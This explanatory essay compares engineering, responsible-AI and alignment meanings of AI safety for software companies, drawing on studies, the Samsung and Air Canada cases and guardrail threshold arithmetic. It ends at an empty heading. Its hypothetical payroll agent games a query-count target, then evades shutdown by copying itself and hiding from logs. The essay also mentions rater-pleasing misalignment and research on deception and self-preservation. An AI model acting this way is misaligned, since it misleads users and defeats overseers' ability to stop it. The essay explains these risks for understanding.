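# What ordinary software companies mean by AI safety

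## Three meanings of AI safety

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Several professions use the term, but they disagree about which harms it covers. A researcher who trains large language models and a developer at a payroll software company may both say they work on AI safety but mean different things.

A researcher who talks about AI safety may have in mind a model that deceives the people who test it, while a software developer may have in mind an assistant that shows one employee another's salary. Scholars have not settled on a definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest one, that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI, and argue that it fits badly with the way safety researchers and their organisations talk. Participants in a US National Science Foundation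 workshop also could not agree on one concise definition. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), their uses of "safety" ranged from a small drone not hitting the ceiling to "avoiding catastrophic failures".

Safety engineering, the corporate work called responsible AI, and alignment research all use the word "safety", which causes much of the confusion. What each tradition can do about a harm depends on where in the supply chain its practitioners work.

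### Who controls what

An ordinary software company builds or runs software that uses AI models but does not train the most capable models itself. The companies that do train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are frontier developers. For example, a hypothetical payroll firm might rent access to a frontier developer's model, connect it to payroll records and sell the resulting assistant to a supermarket chain, where a cashier uses it to ask a question about pay.

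| Link in the chain | What it controls | What it usually cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the frontier developer) | Training data and methods, the model's built-in refusals, the release of new versions | The payroll records, and what the cashier does with an answer |
| Software company (the payroll firm) | The model's standing instructions, the records it can read, the filters on what goes in and comes out | The training data, and why the model gave a particular answer |
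| Business customer (the supermarket chain) | Whether to switch the assistant on, which staff may use it, who checks its answers | The instructions and the model |
| End user (the cashier) | The question, and whether to act on the answer | Nearly everything else |

A provider supplies a model or an AI system, and a deployer uses it in its own product or operations. The payroll firm is therefore a deployer of the frontier developer's model and the provider of the supermarket's assistant. EU law defines the terms more strictly. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for something other than personal, non-professional activity. The Act uses "downstream provider"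 for a company that builds a model into its own system, including a model it gets from someone else by contract. So the payroll firm is legally the provider of its assistant, although it trained no model, and the supermarket is the deployer.

Companies that deploy another developer's general-purpose AI can find it hard to judge how dangerous it is. They know how they will use the model, but Ibrahim Habli of the University of York points out in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) that they often lack the access to the model and its data that they would need to estimate how likely harm is. The frontier developer has that access but, Habli observes, often avoids specifying any particular purpose for the model.

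### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Safety engineers have the oldest and most exact of the three meanings. Their general standard for electronic and programmable equipment is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The commission's guide to the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and counts damage to property or the environment only if it leads to people being hurt. The standard's 2010 edition, as quoted in Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022), defines harm more broadly, including damage to property or the environment even when no one is hurt. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on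 the current values of their society.

The guide explains the method with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. Someone will lift the cover to clean the blade, so they might conclude that the cover must not rise more than 5 millimetres before a brake comes on, and that the blade must stop within one second. Then they assess how badly the operator could be hurt if the brake fails, from a bruise to a lost hand, and how often anyone lifts the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. These answers determine how reliable the brake has to be. IEC 61508 has four levels of reliability. For a safety function that has to act only occasionally, the lowest level allows a dangerous failure on fewer than one demand in ten, and the highest on fewer than one in ten thousand.

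Habli applies this tradition to AI almost word for word, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" matters because engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including its users and workplace, rather than of a model on its own.

Engineers in this tradition also distinguish between a system being safe and a system doing what its designers wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement, which describes what the designers want, is that the car get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could fully meet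 the first requirement and still cause a crash. Khlaaf objects that AI developers treat a system as safe if it does what they intended, when the intended behaviour may itself cause harm.

### One value beside fairness and privacy

Responsible AI is the usual corporate name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and many companies first set up programmes for AI harm under this name, from about 2018. Safety is one value among several in this work. For example, Habli reproduces an argument diagram whose top claim, about justice, is that the benefits of a system, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected. The claim that the system does no unjustified harm is one branch below it.

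Suppose the payroll firm adds a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks down people with career gaps, many of them mothers. Nobody is injured and no property is damaged, and the tool may be doing what its designers specified. A responsible-AI reviewer would still call this a fairness failure, and might never use the word "safety".

Research on AI often divides the same way. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that uses language models to classify research papers, puts discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions under AI ethics. It reserves AI safety for work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper on social bias counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. *Whose Safety?* acknowledges that this is a choice of definition and that its results on race research partly follow from it.

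Khlaaf, by contrast, lists biased language-model output in a hazard table like those engineers use for machinery, and rates its severity "critical" and its likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The boundary between engineering and responsible AI therefore depends largely on which harms the analyst chooses to include in the table.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Alignment research has different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a very capable AI might end human civilisation, and to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned this worry into a technical programme. For people in this tradition, safety means preventing misalignment and loss of control.

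*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment and loss of control from the developer's perspective. A misaligned system pursues objectives that the people it answers to did not intend. Loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. In ordinary speech, the term also covers being unable to correct or stop the system.

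The payroll firm might give an AI agent, a system that takes actions with software tools over several steps, the job of clearing a backlog of pay queries, and score it on how many remain open. If the agent closes them all without answering any, it is misaligned, because it is pursuing a low count that nobody wanted for its own sake. An administrator might then order the agent to stop, only to find that it has used stored passwords to start copies of itself on other machines and has hidden them from the logs. If the firm cannot find and halt the copies, it has lost control.

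A system that robustly pursues what its developers intend stays controllable, but Uuk and colleagues note that enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control. The payroll firm, for example, can reopen the queries and withdraw the agent's access. Uuk and colleagues also borrow a scale from earlier work that grades loss of control by severity and by how hard the consequences are to interrupt. The closed queries would count as a "deviation", and only something both grave and persistent would be "strict" loss of control.

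Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to the frightening version, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and called the case for it "weakly plausible". They were grading the evidence, not estimating a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study was rated highly for how well its findings would apply to real use outside the laboratory. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which were already a generation behind the most advanced ones when it was published, so it cannot show that newer systems are safe.

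Their review leaves out a more gradual kind of loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. An example would be a payroll department where nobody remembers how to check a payslip by hand. An ordinary company would probably recognise this kind most easily.

The vocabulary changes even within this tradition. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a colleague of its author who does "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the colleague might have said the reverse.

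### How the word widened

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) attribute this range of meanings to "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way ideas about harm expand over time. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Its meaning spread sideways, to new settings such as offices and the internet, and downwards, to acts that were milder or happened only once. Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' definition of safety as their baseline and argue that its meaning in AI has expanded in both directions.

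Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of safety has expanded sideways to include two more kinds of harm. One is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic institutions. Their evidence includes a description of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among safety matters, and a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which sets societal harms beside misuse and loss of control. The other is existential risk, for which they cite research groups and individual researchers who describe safety as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. The meaning has also expanded downward to include less severe harms to health. Engineers traditionally counted death, injury and severe psychological damage. Fearnley and Habli point to researchers who now want safety tests to cover users' emotional wellbeing, and to the EU AI Act's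 ban on certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm.

The documents show that wide definitions now exist in influential places. They are weaker evidence of how common those definitions are, since Fearnley and Habli quote selected texts and do not measure usage over time. None of their examples of the wider meaning comes from an ordinary software company. Their case for treating existential risk as concept creep is also debatable. If the history in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* is correct, concern about existential risk came from philosophy, which had its own idea of safety. The two traditions may therefore have come to share a name without either stretching the other's concept.

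Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the change is progress or regress. They think it can help, because a company that has to say which harms it means will write a clearer safety case, the structured argument engineers use to justify calling a system acceptably safe. They also report drawbacks. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 summit that safety now included "pretty much all values under the sun", and other researchers resent the association with existential risk. Developers may also present a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in safety.

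Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the White House's AI Bill of Rights with the California bill SB 1047 and finds that they define safety differently. A company's model could therefore be safe under the California bill and still fall short of the AI Bill of Rights.

### One wrong answer, recorded three times

The cashier from the earlier example is recovering from an operation and asks the assistant whether she will get sick pay. It confidently tells her that part-time staff do not qualify, so she goes back to work a week early and her wound reopens. The assistant's answer is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

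A safety engineer would record the false advice about sick pay as a hazard, along with the injury that resulted. The engineer would then estimate how often such answers occur and how much harm they can cause, and add a control, perhaps by sending every question about entitlement to a person. If the cashier had lost only a week's pay, an engineer who kept to the IEC definition might have recorded nothing.

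A responsible-AI reviewer would want to see the error rates for part-time and full-time staff. If most of the part-timers are women, the mistake may amount to discrimination, even if nobody is physically harmed. The reviewer would also ask whether the cashier knew that a machine was answering and how she could have challenged the answer. The chat log now contains a note about her operation, which would be a privacy problem even if the answer had been right.

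An alignment researcher would ask why the model answered as it did. If it didn't know the rule, this is an ordinary error and would interest the researcher little. But training may have rewarded confident replies because the people rating them liked confidence. In that case the model has learned to please people when its developers wanted it to inform them. This is misalignment, and the same tendency may appear in other products that use the model. The payroll firm has not lost control of the assistant, since it can switch it off the same day.

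The payroll firm can act on nearly everything the engineer and the reviewer would write down, but it cannot inspect the model's training. The model provider can, though it has no reason to unless somebody passes the complaint on to it.

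## 2018 to 2022: companies meet AI harm as fairness and privacy

In the years before chatbots became widely used, staff at technology companies learned about AI harm mainly from privacy law, from complaints and news stories about biased products, and from academic research on fairness.

Most of the evidence about those years comes from interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners, the people who build, test, buy or govern AI systems in companies. They searched computer-science databases and journals in other fields for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025, and the oldest they found were two from 2019. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of about 27 people per study. Surveys appeared in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in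 which a researcher watches people at work, and only two included controlled experiments. The review is therefore better evidence of what practitioners told researchers than of what they did at work.

The review has other limits. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they review. Most participants are Western, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues also report in one passage that around 80% of the papers had US participants, and in another that 38% did. They do not explain the difference, so neither figure is reliable.

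### Privacy came with a law attached

Researchers who interviewed developers between 2019 and 2022 often found that the developers had never thought of fairness or explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave a particular result) as part of their job. Some developers believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was the main exception, which Deng and colleagues attribute to laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Even so, developers usually saw privacy as an issue for software in general rather than AI in particular.

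If the payroll firm from the earlier example had European customers, it would have had to protect their salary records under the GDPR even before it used any AI. Adding a model to an existing privacy routine takes less persuasion than starting a fairness programme.

Awareness of responsible AI varied by country for the same reason. Practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and other European countries were consistently more aware of it, and often said they knew its concepts from the GDPR. In the United States and Britain, people more often learned about it through a new company policy or public debate. Several studies of Asian practitioners found enthusiasm for technical progress and less concern about harm, though nine papers are limited evidence for a whole continent.

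### Fairness was a fault that customers found

The best early evidence on fairness comes from *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people to see how common the interviewees' problems were. The products included web search, translation, tutoring software and chatbots. In the first interviews, the researchers deliberately did not define "fairness". If a product manager asked, they broadly described fairness problems as a system performing differently for different groups in ways people may consider undesirable.

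Teams mostly dealt with unfairness after a customer complained, although they looked for security holes before attackers could find them. A software engineer who worked on image classification told interviewers that a team had to release its model, and "then you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". About half of survey respondents said that their teams had discovered serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies.

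Many teams also suspected that they were missing fairness issues. Among respondents who answered a question about past problems, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness issue in its products. Of those whose team had found none, 80% thought some might have gone unnoticed. Yet 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and only 21% said it did so "a lot" or "a great deal". Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press, so their respondents may have cared more about fairness than the industry as a whole.

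Of the respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness issue, 73% had collected more training data. One team had an image-captioning product that often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team found the error with a carefully built test set and traced it to an imbalance in the training images. An engineer on another team, which scored school essays automatically, explained that scoring African American students fairly required examples of African American students who had scored highly, and the team's data contained very few.

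This remedy requires a company to train its own model or at least influence the training data. About two-thirds of the survey respondents had some control over data collection. A company that rents a pre-trained model from somebody else lacks most of that control. It can test the model for bias, but it cannot add the missing essays to the training data.

Protecting privacy sometimes made fairness harder to achieve. A team can't check whether a product works worse for one ethnic group unless it knows who belongs to that group. School policies and student-privacy law often prevented companies that sold software to American schools from collecting this information. A team working on automated hiring built a tool, the "SETHtimator", that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team found it unreliable and decided against using it.

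### What people meant when they ranked safety

Deng and colleagues report that privacy came first in all four studies they found comparing how practitioners ranked the values of responsible AI. Fairness and transparency ranked near the top in two of the studies, but below safety, reliability and accountability in the other two.

One of the four does not fit this summary well. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 743 members of the US public, 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data, and 175 AI practitioners. Each respondent chose the five most important values from a list of 12. Among the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the public did, and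 safety and performance less often. Privacy did better when respondents had to choose between two values, with most preferring it to fairness and most preferring it to performance. Whether privacy comes "first" therefore depends partly on how the researchers asked.

The survey defined a safe system as one that "performs reliably and safely" and whose developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm. Jakesch and colleagues had originally called this value "non-maleficence", but changed the name because people in their trial runs did not understand it. Their examples were a medical system that predicts disease, a bank's loan system, targeted advertising and film recommendations. "Autonomy" was also on the list, but it meant people's control over their own lives, not an AI system acting alone. Respondents who ranked safety low were giving their view of dependable products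 rather than misalignment, so the survey doesn't prove that AI practitioners cared less about AI safety than everyone else.

The difference between practitioners and the public may also reflect who answered the survey. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through Twitter, and only 140 remained in the analysis after attention checks. Among practitioners, 52% leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, also criticizes the survey for recording which values people chose but not how they reasoned about them.

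### Could engineers' methods help?

Practitioners who accepted that their products could do harm still needed a way to decide which harms mattered most. Safety engineers have had methods for this for decades. In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether two of those methods would suit machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Most interviewees were researchers, advisers or managers who assessed the social and ethical risks of AI, and only two were engineers.

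The interviewees had no agreed definition of the risks they assessed. Some talked about harm to users, others about harm to marginalised communities, and others about breaches of the company's published AI principles. A few thought in terms of human rights. One product manager said sociologists started from harm, whereas engineers often started from failure. People at four of the six companies described a formal ethics review, but product teams used optional reviews unevenly.

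The older of the two methods is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA. Suppose the payroll firm applies it to the tool that ranks job applicants. The team lists each step the tool performs and asks how that step could go wrong. When the tool reads an applicant's work history, it might treat a career gap as a sign of poor performance. The team scores this failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores. Scores of 8, 6 and 7 give a risk priority number of 336. A crash might score 5 for severity, 4 for frequency and only 1 for detection, because everyone would notice it at once. Its risk priority number would be 20, so the team would deal with the career gaps first.

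A team using System Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts with the losses that people want to avoid, such as a qualified mother missing out on a job. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback they get. For instance, a recruiter sets the tool's criteria, and the tool determines which applications the recruiter sees. The team then asks what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong or badly timed. Such problems can cause harm even if no single part has failed.

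Most interviewees liked the structure of both methods, but they also saw problems. FMEA could miss the social setting in which people use a product, and an STPA diagram could reduce complicated social relations to a few arrows. One research scientist said nobody could tell whether some of the harms were 10% or 90% likely, which makes any likelihood score doubtful. A product manager thought the methods were so far from the industry's engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Interviewees also questioned how either method could work for a large language model, which may have no defined use or a great many. Habli later raised the same problem.

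The interviewees, who were not safety engineers, were giving first impressions. They discussed each method for about ten minutes after a five-minute introduction that used a car tyre or a surgical technique as an example. Rismani and colleagues learned that practitioners wanted more structure, but they did not test whether either method would have prevented any harm.

Companies could in principle have used STPA to talk about loss of control, because it is a method for analysing what happens when a controller's instructions fail. The interviewees instead imagined diagrams of their company's internal processes, or of people using a product. Even when one of them described how a chatbot might fail, the example was a fairness problem, in which people from poorer postcodes got worse answers.

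### The policy and the product launch

By the early 2020s many large companies had published AI principles and hired people to apply them. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked, or had worked, mainly on responsible AI. The interviewees' companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Colleagues were usually friendly towards the ethics workers, but the policies had little influence on how teams built products. Organisation scholars call this gap between policy and practice decoupling.

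Launch dates, performance targets and frequent reorganisations made ethics work harder. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay its release. Companies judged teams on revenue or user numbers, and the benefit of preventing a harm was hard to prove. When ethics workers recommended a toolkit for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, but often no law or standard set a required score. Reorganisations broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

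Ethics workers adapted their language. One interviewee very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to machine-learning teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This probably got more done, but a company could then fix a harm without its engineers learning that it was harmful.

Employees who raised problems could put themselves at risk. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if something went wrong near a launch, and he had no protection. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The 25 who agreed may not be typical, but fear of employers could have deterred critics as easily as satisfied staff.

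Small companies rarely had an ethics team. For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality*, Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues (2022) interviewed one person at each of 12 companies that developed AI applications in Finland. Ten of the companies had fewer than 250 employees, so this sample is the closest of these studies to ordinary software companies. Some made customer-service chatbots, and others made lighting, sensor or planning systems.

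The client had most of the influence. Usually one person at the client company told the developers what the system should do, and the developers tested early versions with clients rather than with the eventual users. In ten of the 12 companies, designers who specialised in users' needs worked separately from the AI team and joined only after the model was working. Hartikainen and colleagues also found little understanding of AI in terms of values. In the payroll example, a manager at the supermarket chain would set the requirements and nobody would ask the cashier, so a concern that the manager did not raise might never reach the developers.

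Twelve interviews in one country cannot represent the whole industry, but they suggest that large companies' ethics programmes are a poor guide to what smaller companies were doing. Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about start-ups, where the pressure to survive left even less room for ethics work.

### Awareness grew faster than skill

Practitioners' awareness rose after 2022, but most of the evidence compares different groups of people. In a 2024 survey, for example, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important than in Holstein and colleagues' survey, but the two surveys differed in sampling and design. Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* offers a better comparison, with 55 interviews of AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part in both rounds. They saw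 a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible-AI work.

Those 26 people's interviews are the clearest evidence of change in the review, because a change in the sample cannot explain what they said. But they were reporting their own impressions, and they had three more years in the job by the second interview. Vaast's interviews show that developers noticed a new concern around them, but not that products became less harmful.

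More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review describe practitioners who lacked the expertise or training for the work, and more than 120 report that companies gave the work lower priority than other AI development. Some people who used fairness toolkits tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because other data can reveal a person's sex. If the payroll firm removed sex from its applicant data, the tool could still mark down mothers for their career gaps. Other practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

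### Job titles, review forms and a missing subject

In the early studies, responsible AI usually depended on individual advocates acting on their own initiative. That had begun to change by 2022, when Rismani and colleagues interviewed people with titles such as ethics reviewer and sociotechnical analyst. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Companies also increasingly used fairness checklists, impact assessments and model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose, test results and limits. Some later made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

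These practices had little to do with misalignment. Holstein and colleagues asked about unequal performance, and Jakesch and colleagues' 12 values did not include people's ability to correct or stop an AI system. Rismani and colleagues' interviewees defined risk in terms of company principles, human rights and harm to people. Ali and colleagues included security and sustainability in computing ethics, but their interviewees mostly described conflicts over fairness and product launches.

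The review by Deng and colleagues used a wider search that included the terms "safety", "alignment" and "red team", but its main findings still concern fairness, explainability, privacy, documentation and the organisation of work. One heading uses "misalignment" to mean conflicting priorities inside a company. The review also lists "AI safety" as a keyword and uses the phrase when discussing how hard it is to address problems spread across several suppliers. Its example is a company that wants to check its system for bias while another company holds the sensitive data.

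Part of this silence comes from the researchers' questions, since a practitioner who was asked about fairness may have had no reason to mention a worry about uncontrollable AI. The review by Deng and colleagues also says little about the companies where such worries were most common, and it lists work inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier developers among the subjects that still need study. The evidence supports only the limited claim that, by the end of 2022, companies had staff and forms for finding biased or intrusive products, but those staff had little shared language for a model that pursued the wrong aims.

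## 2023 to 2024: chatbots make safety a matter of leaks and bad outputs

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people registered within five days. Until then, companies had mostly encountered AI harm in single-purpose products that they or their suppliers had built. Now any employee with a browser could send company documents to an outside model, and a company could put a chatbot on its website without training a model. Companies began to worry about what their staff pasted into chatbots and what answers their customers got from them.

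### What staff paste in

Samsung's semiconductor division began letting its engineers use ChatGPT in March 2023. The magazine Economist Korea reported that staff sent it confidential material three times within about three weeks. One engineer asked ChatGPT to fix faulty source code, another asked it to improve code for spotting defective equipment, and a third had it write minutes from the transcript of a recorded meeting. Samsung first capped the length of prompts, then in May banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. Bloomberg, which saw a company memo, reported that Samsung worried that it could not easily retrieve or delete data held on outside servers, and that other users might see it.

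ChatGPT had done what the engineers asked. The danger lay in where their text went, though no public evidence shows that an outsider ever received it. Security advisers still overstated the risk. In ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk*, one of the security firm's executives warned that whatever people typed into ChatGPT became training data and would feed later answers about their organisations. How OpenAI used a message actually depended on the product and its settings. From March 2023, for example, OpenAI did not train by default on what companies sent through its programming interface. A company could therefore reduce the risk when buying the service, by choosing which accounts staff used and what the contract let the provider keep.

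By 2024 programmers commonly used these tools. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, interviewed 19 software practitioners in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States between April and August of that year. All 19 mentioned ChatGPT, and almost all used AI tools in their daily work. Larger commercial companies had stricter rules about risk. Some developers worried little about security or privacy, often because their employer already had thorough controls.

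Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional contacts, so the 19 participants may not be typical. The researchers also treated responsibility as a matter of security and privacy and asked participants about those risks by name. Their study shows how developers thought about leaks, but not whether they had other worries about AI.

### What a chatbot tells a customer

Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the conversation. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused a refund, according to CTV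 News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* quotes the passage in which Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's answer. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

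The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Thompson (2024), writing for the law firm Dentons, explains that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Negligent misrepresentation is an old legal idea, and Rivers did not need a theory of AI to apply it. The chatbot answered Moffatt in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably used older technology, but the reasoning applies equally to newer models.

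The ruling showed companies that a customer can hold them to what their chatbot says, although a small-claims decision does not bind other courts and the sum was small. If the payroll assistant wrongly tells a cashier that part-time staff get no sick pay, neither the payroll firm nor the supermarket should expect to avoid liability by blaming the model.

### How a guardrail works

A company cannot have a person read every conversation, so it adds guardrails, which are filters or rules that check a model's inputs and outputs and block any that break a policy.

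The payroll firm would start with the policy, which might forbid the assistant to help anyone harass a colleague or hurt themselves. The firm would then turn the policy into a list of hazard categories, each with a definition and examples of what does and doesn't count. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples, scores each message from 0 to 1 in every category. If a message scores 0.83 for self-harm and the firm has set the threshold for that category at 0.7, the software blocks the message and shows the cashier a standard reply, perhaps with a helpline number. If the message scores below the threshold, it goes to the assistant. A second check can apply the same steps to the assistant's answer before the cashier sees it.

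The score reflects how closely the text fits a category, not how likely anyone is to be harmed. An employee's question about leave after a brother's suicide may get a high score for self-harm, so the firm has to decide how many such employees it is willing to turn away.

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it blocks. The figures in this table are invented.

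| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages let through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (lenient) | 75% | 1% | 75 | 25 | 99 |
| 0.7 (middle) | 90% | 2% | 90 | 10 | 198 |
| 0.5 (strict) | 97% | 6% | 97 | 3 | 594 |

Even at the middle setting, which looks accurate, the filter blocks 288 messages, and only 90 of them are harmful. More than two-thirds of the blocked messages are legitimate because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them blocks many.

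Each stricter setting also blocks more harmless messages for every additional harmful one it stops. Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 15 more harmful messages and blocks 99 more harmless ones, or about seven for each harmful one. Moving from middle to strict stops only seven more harmful messages and blocks another 396 harmless ones, or about 57 for each. The strict setting makes sense only if the team thinks that letting one harmful message through is worse than turning away 57 people with ordinary questions. That might be true for bomb-making instructions but probably not for a rude joke, so a firm may want a different threshold for each category.

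The result also depends on who uses the product. If only 0.1% of the payroll firm's messages are harmful, the middle setting blocks nine harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the same filter would look much better, because about 98% of the messages it blocked would be harmful. A firm relying on such a test could badly underestimate how often the filter will annoy its users.

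### What the hazard lists cover

Most ordinary companies start from hazard categories that someone else wrote. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that companies can download, launched in December 2023 with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 3 expanded the list to 14 in July 2024, following categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, kept the 14 and can check images as well as text.

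MLCommons used 12 categories for AILuminate, a benchmark which it launched in December 2024. AILuminate scores a model's answers to a standard set of test prompts before a company uses the model, whereas Llama Guard checks individual messages while the product is running. MLCommons later added more languages and a separate test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

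Microsoft's cloud service, Azure AI Content Safety, has a shorter core list: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It gives each message a severity level, and the customer chooses the level at which to block.

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | AILuminate 1.0 | Azure's four core categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, self-harm, sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other crimes and weapons of mass harm | Yes | Yes | Partly |
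| Privacy, defamation, intellectual property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unqualified medical, legal or financial advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model's own aims | No | No | No |

None of these lists would reliably have caught the two failures that made companies worry. The privacy categories cover people's personal information, but Samsung's engineers had pasted in source code. Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement fares that contained nothing violent, hateful or obscene. Microsoft sells a different check for wrong answers, groundedness detection, which compares an answer with documents the customer supplies. It could have flagged the chatbot's answer if Air Canada had supplied the right policy, but it cannot correct an error in the policy document itself.

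The lists also leave out misalignment, because their categories describe what a text contains. A model can deceive the people testing it in language that a content filter would allow. The closest Microsoft's service comes to checking for misalignment is a newer feature, task adherence, which looks for planned actions that do not fit what the user asked an AI agent to do. It might stop the payroll agent from closing a query it had not answered, but it would not show whether the agent had misunderstood the instruction or had learned to pursue a low count.

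A product manager at a payroll firm who buys a "content safety" service can therefore reasonably believe that the firm has dealt with AI safety. The service addresses real harms, and the firm can install it in an afternoon, but an alignment researcher would say that it does not address the main problem.

### Benchmark scores and running products

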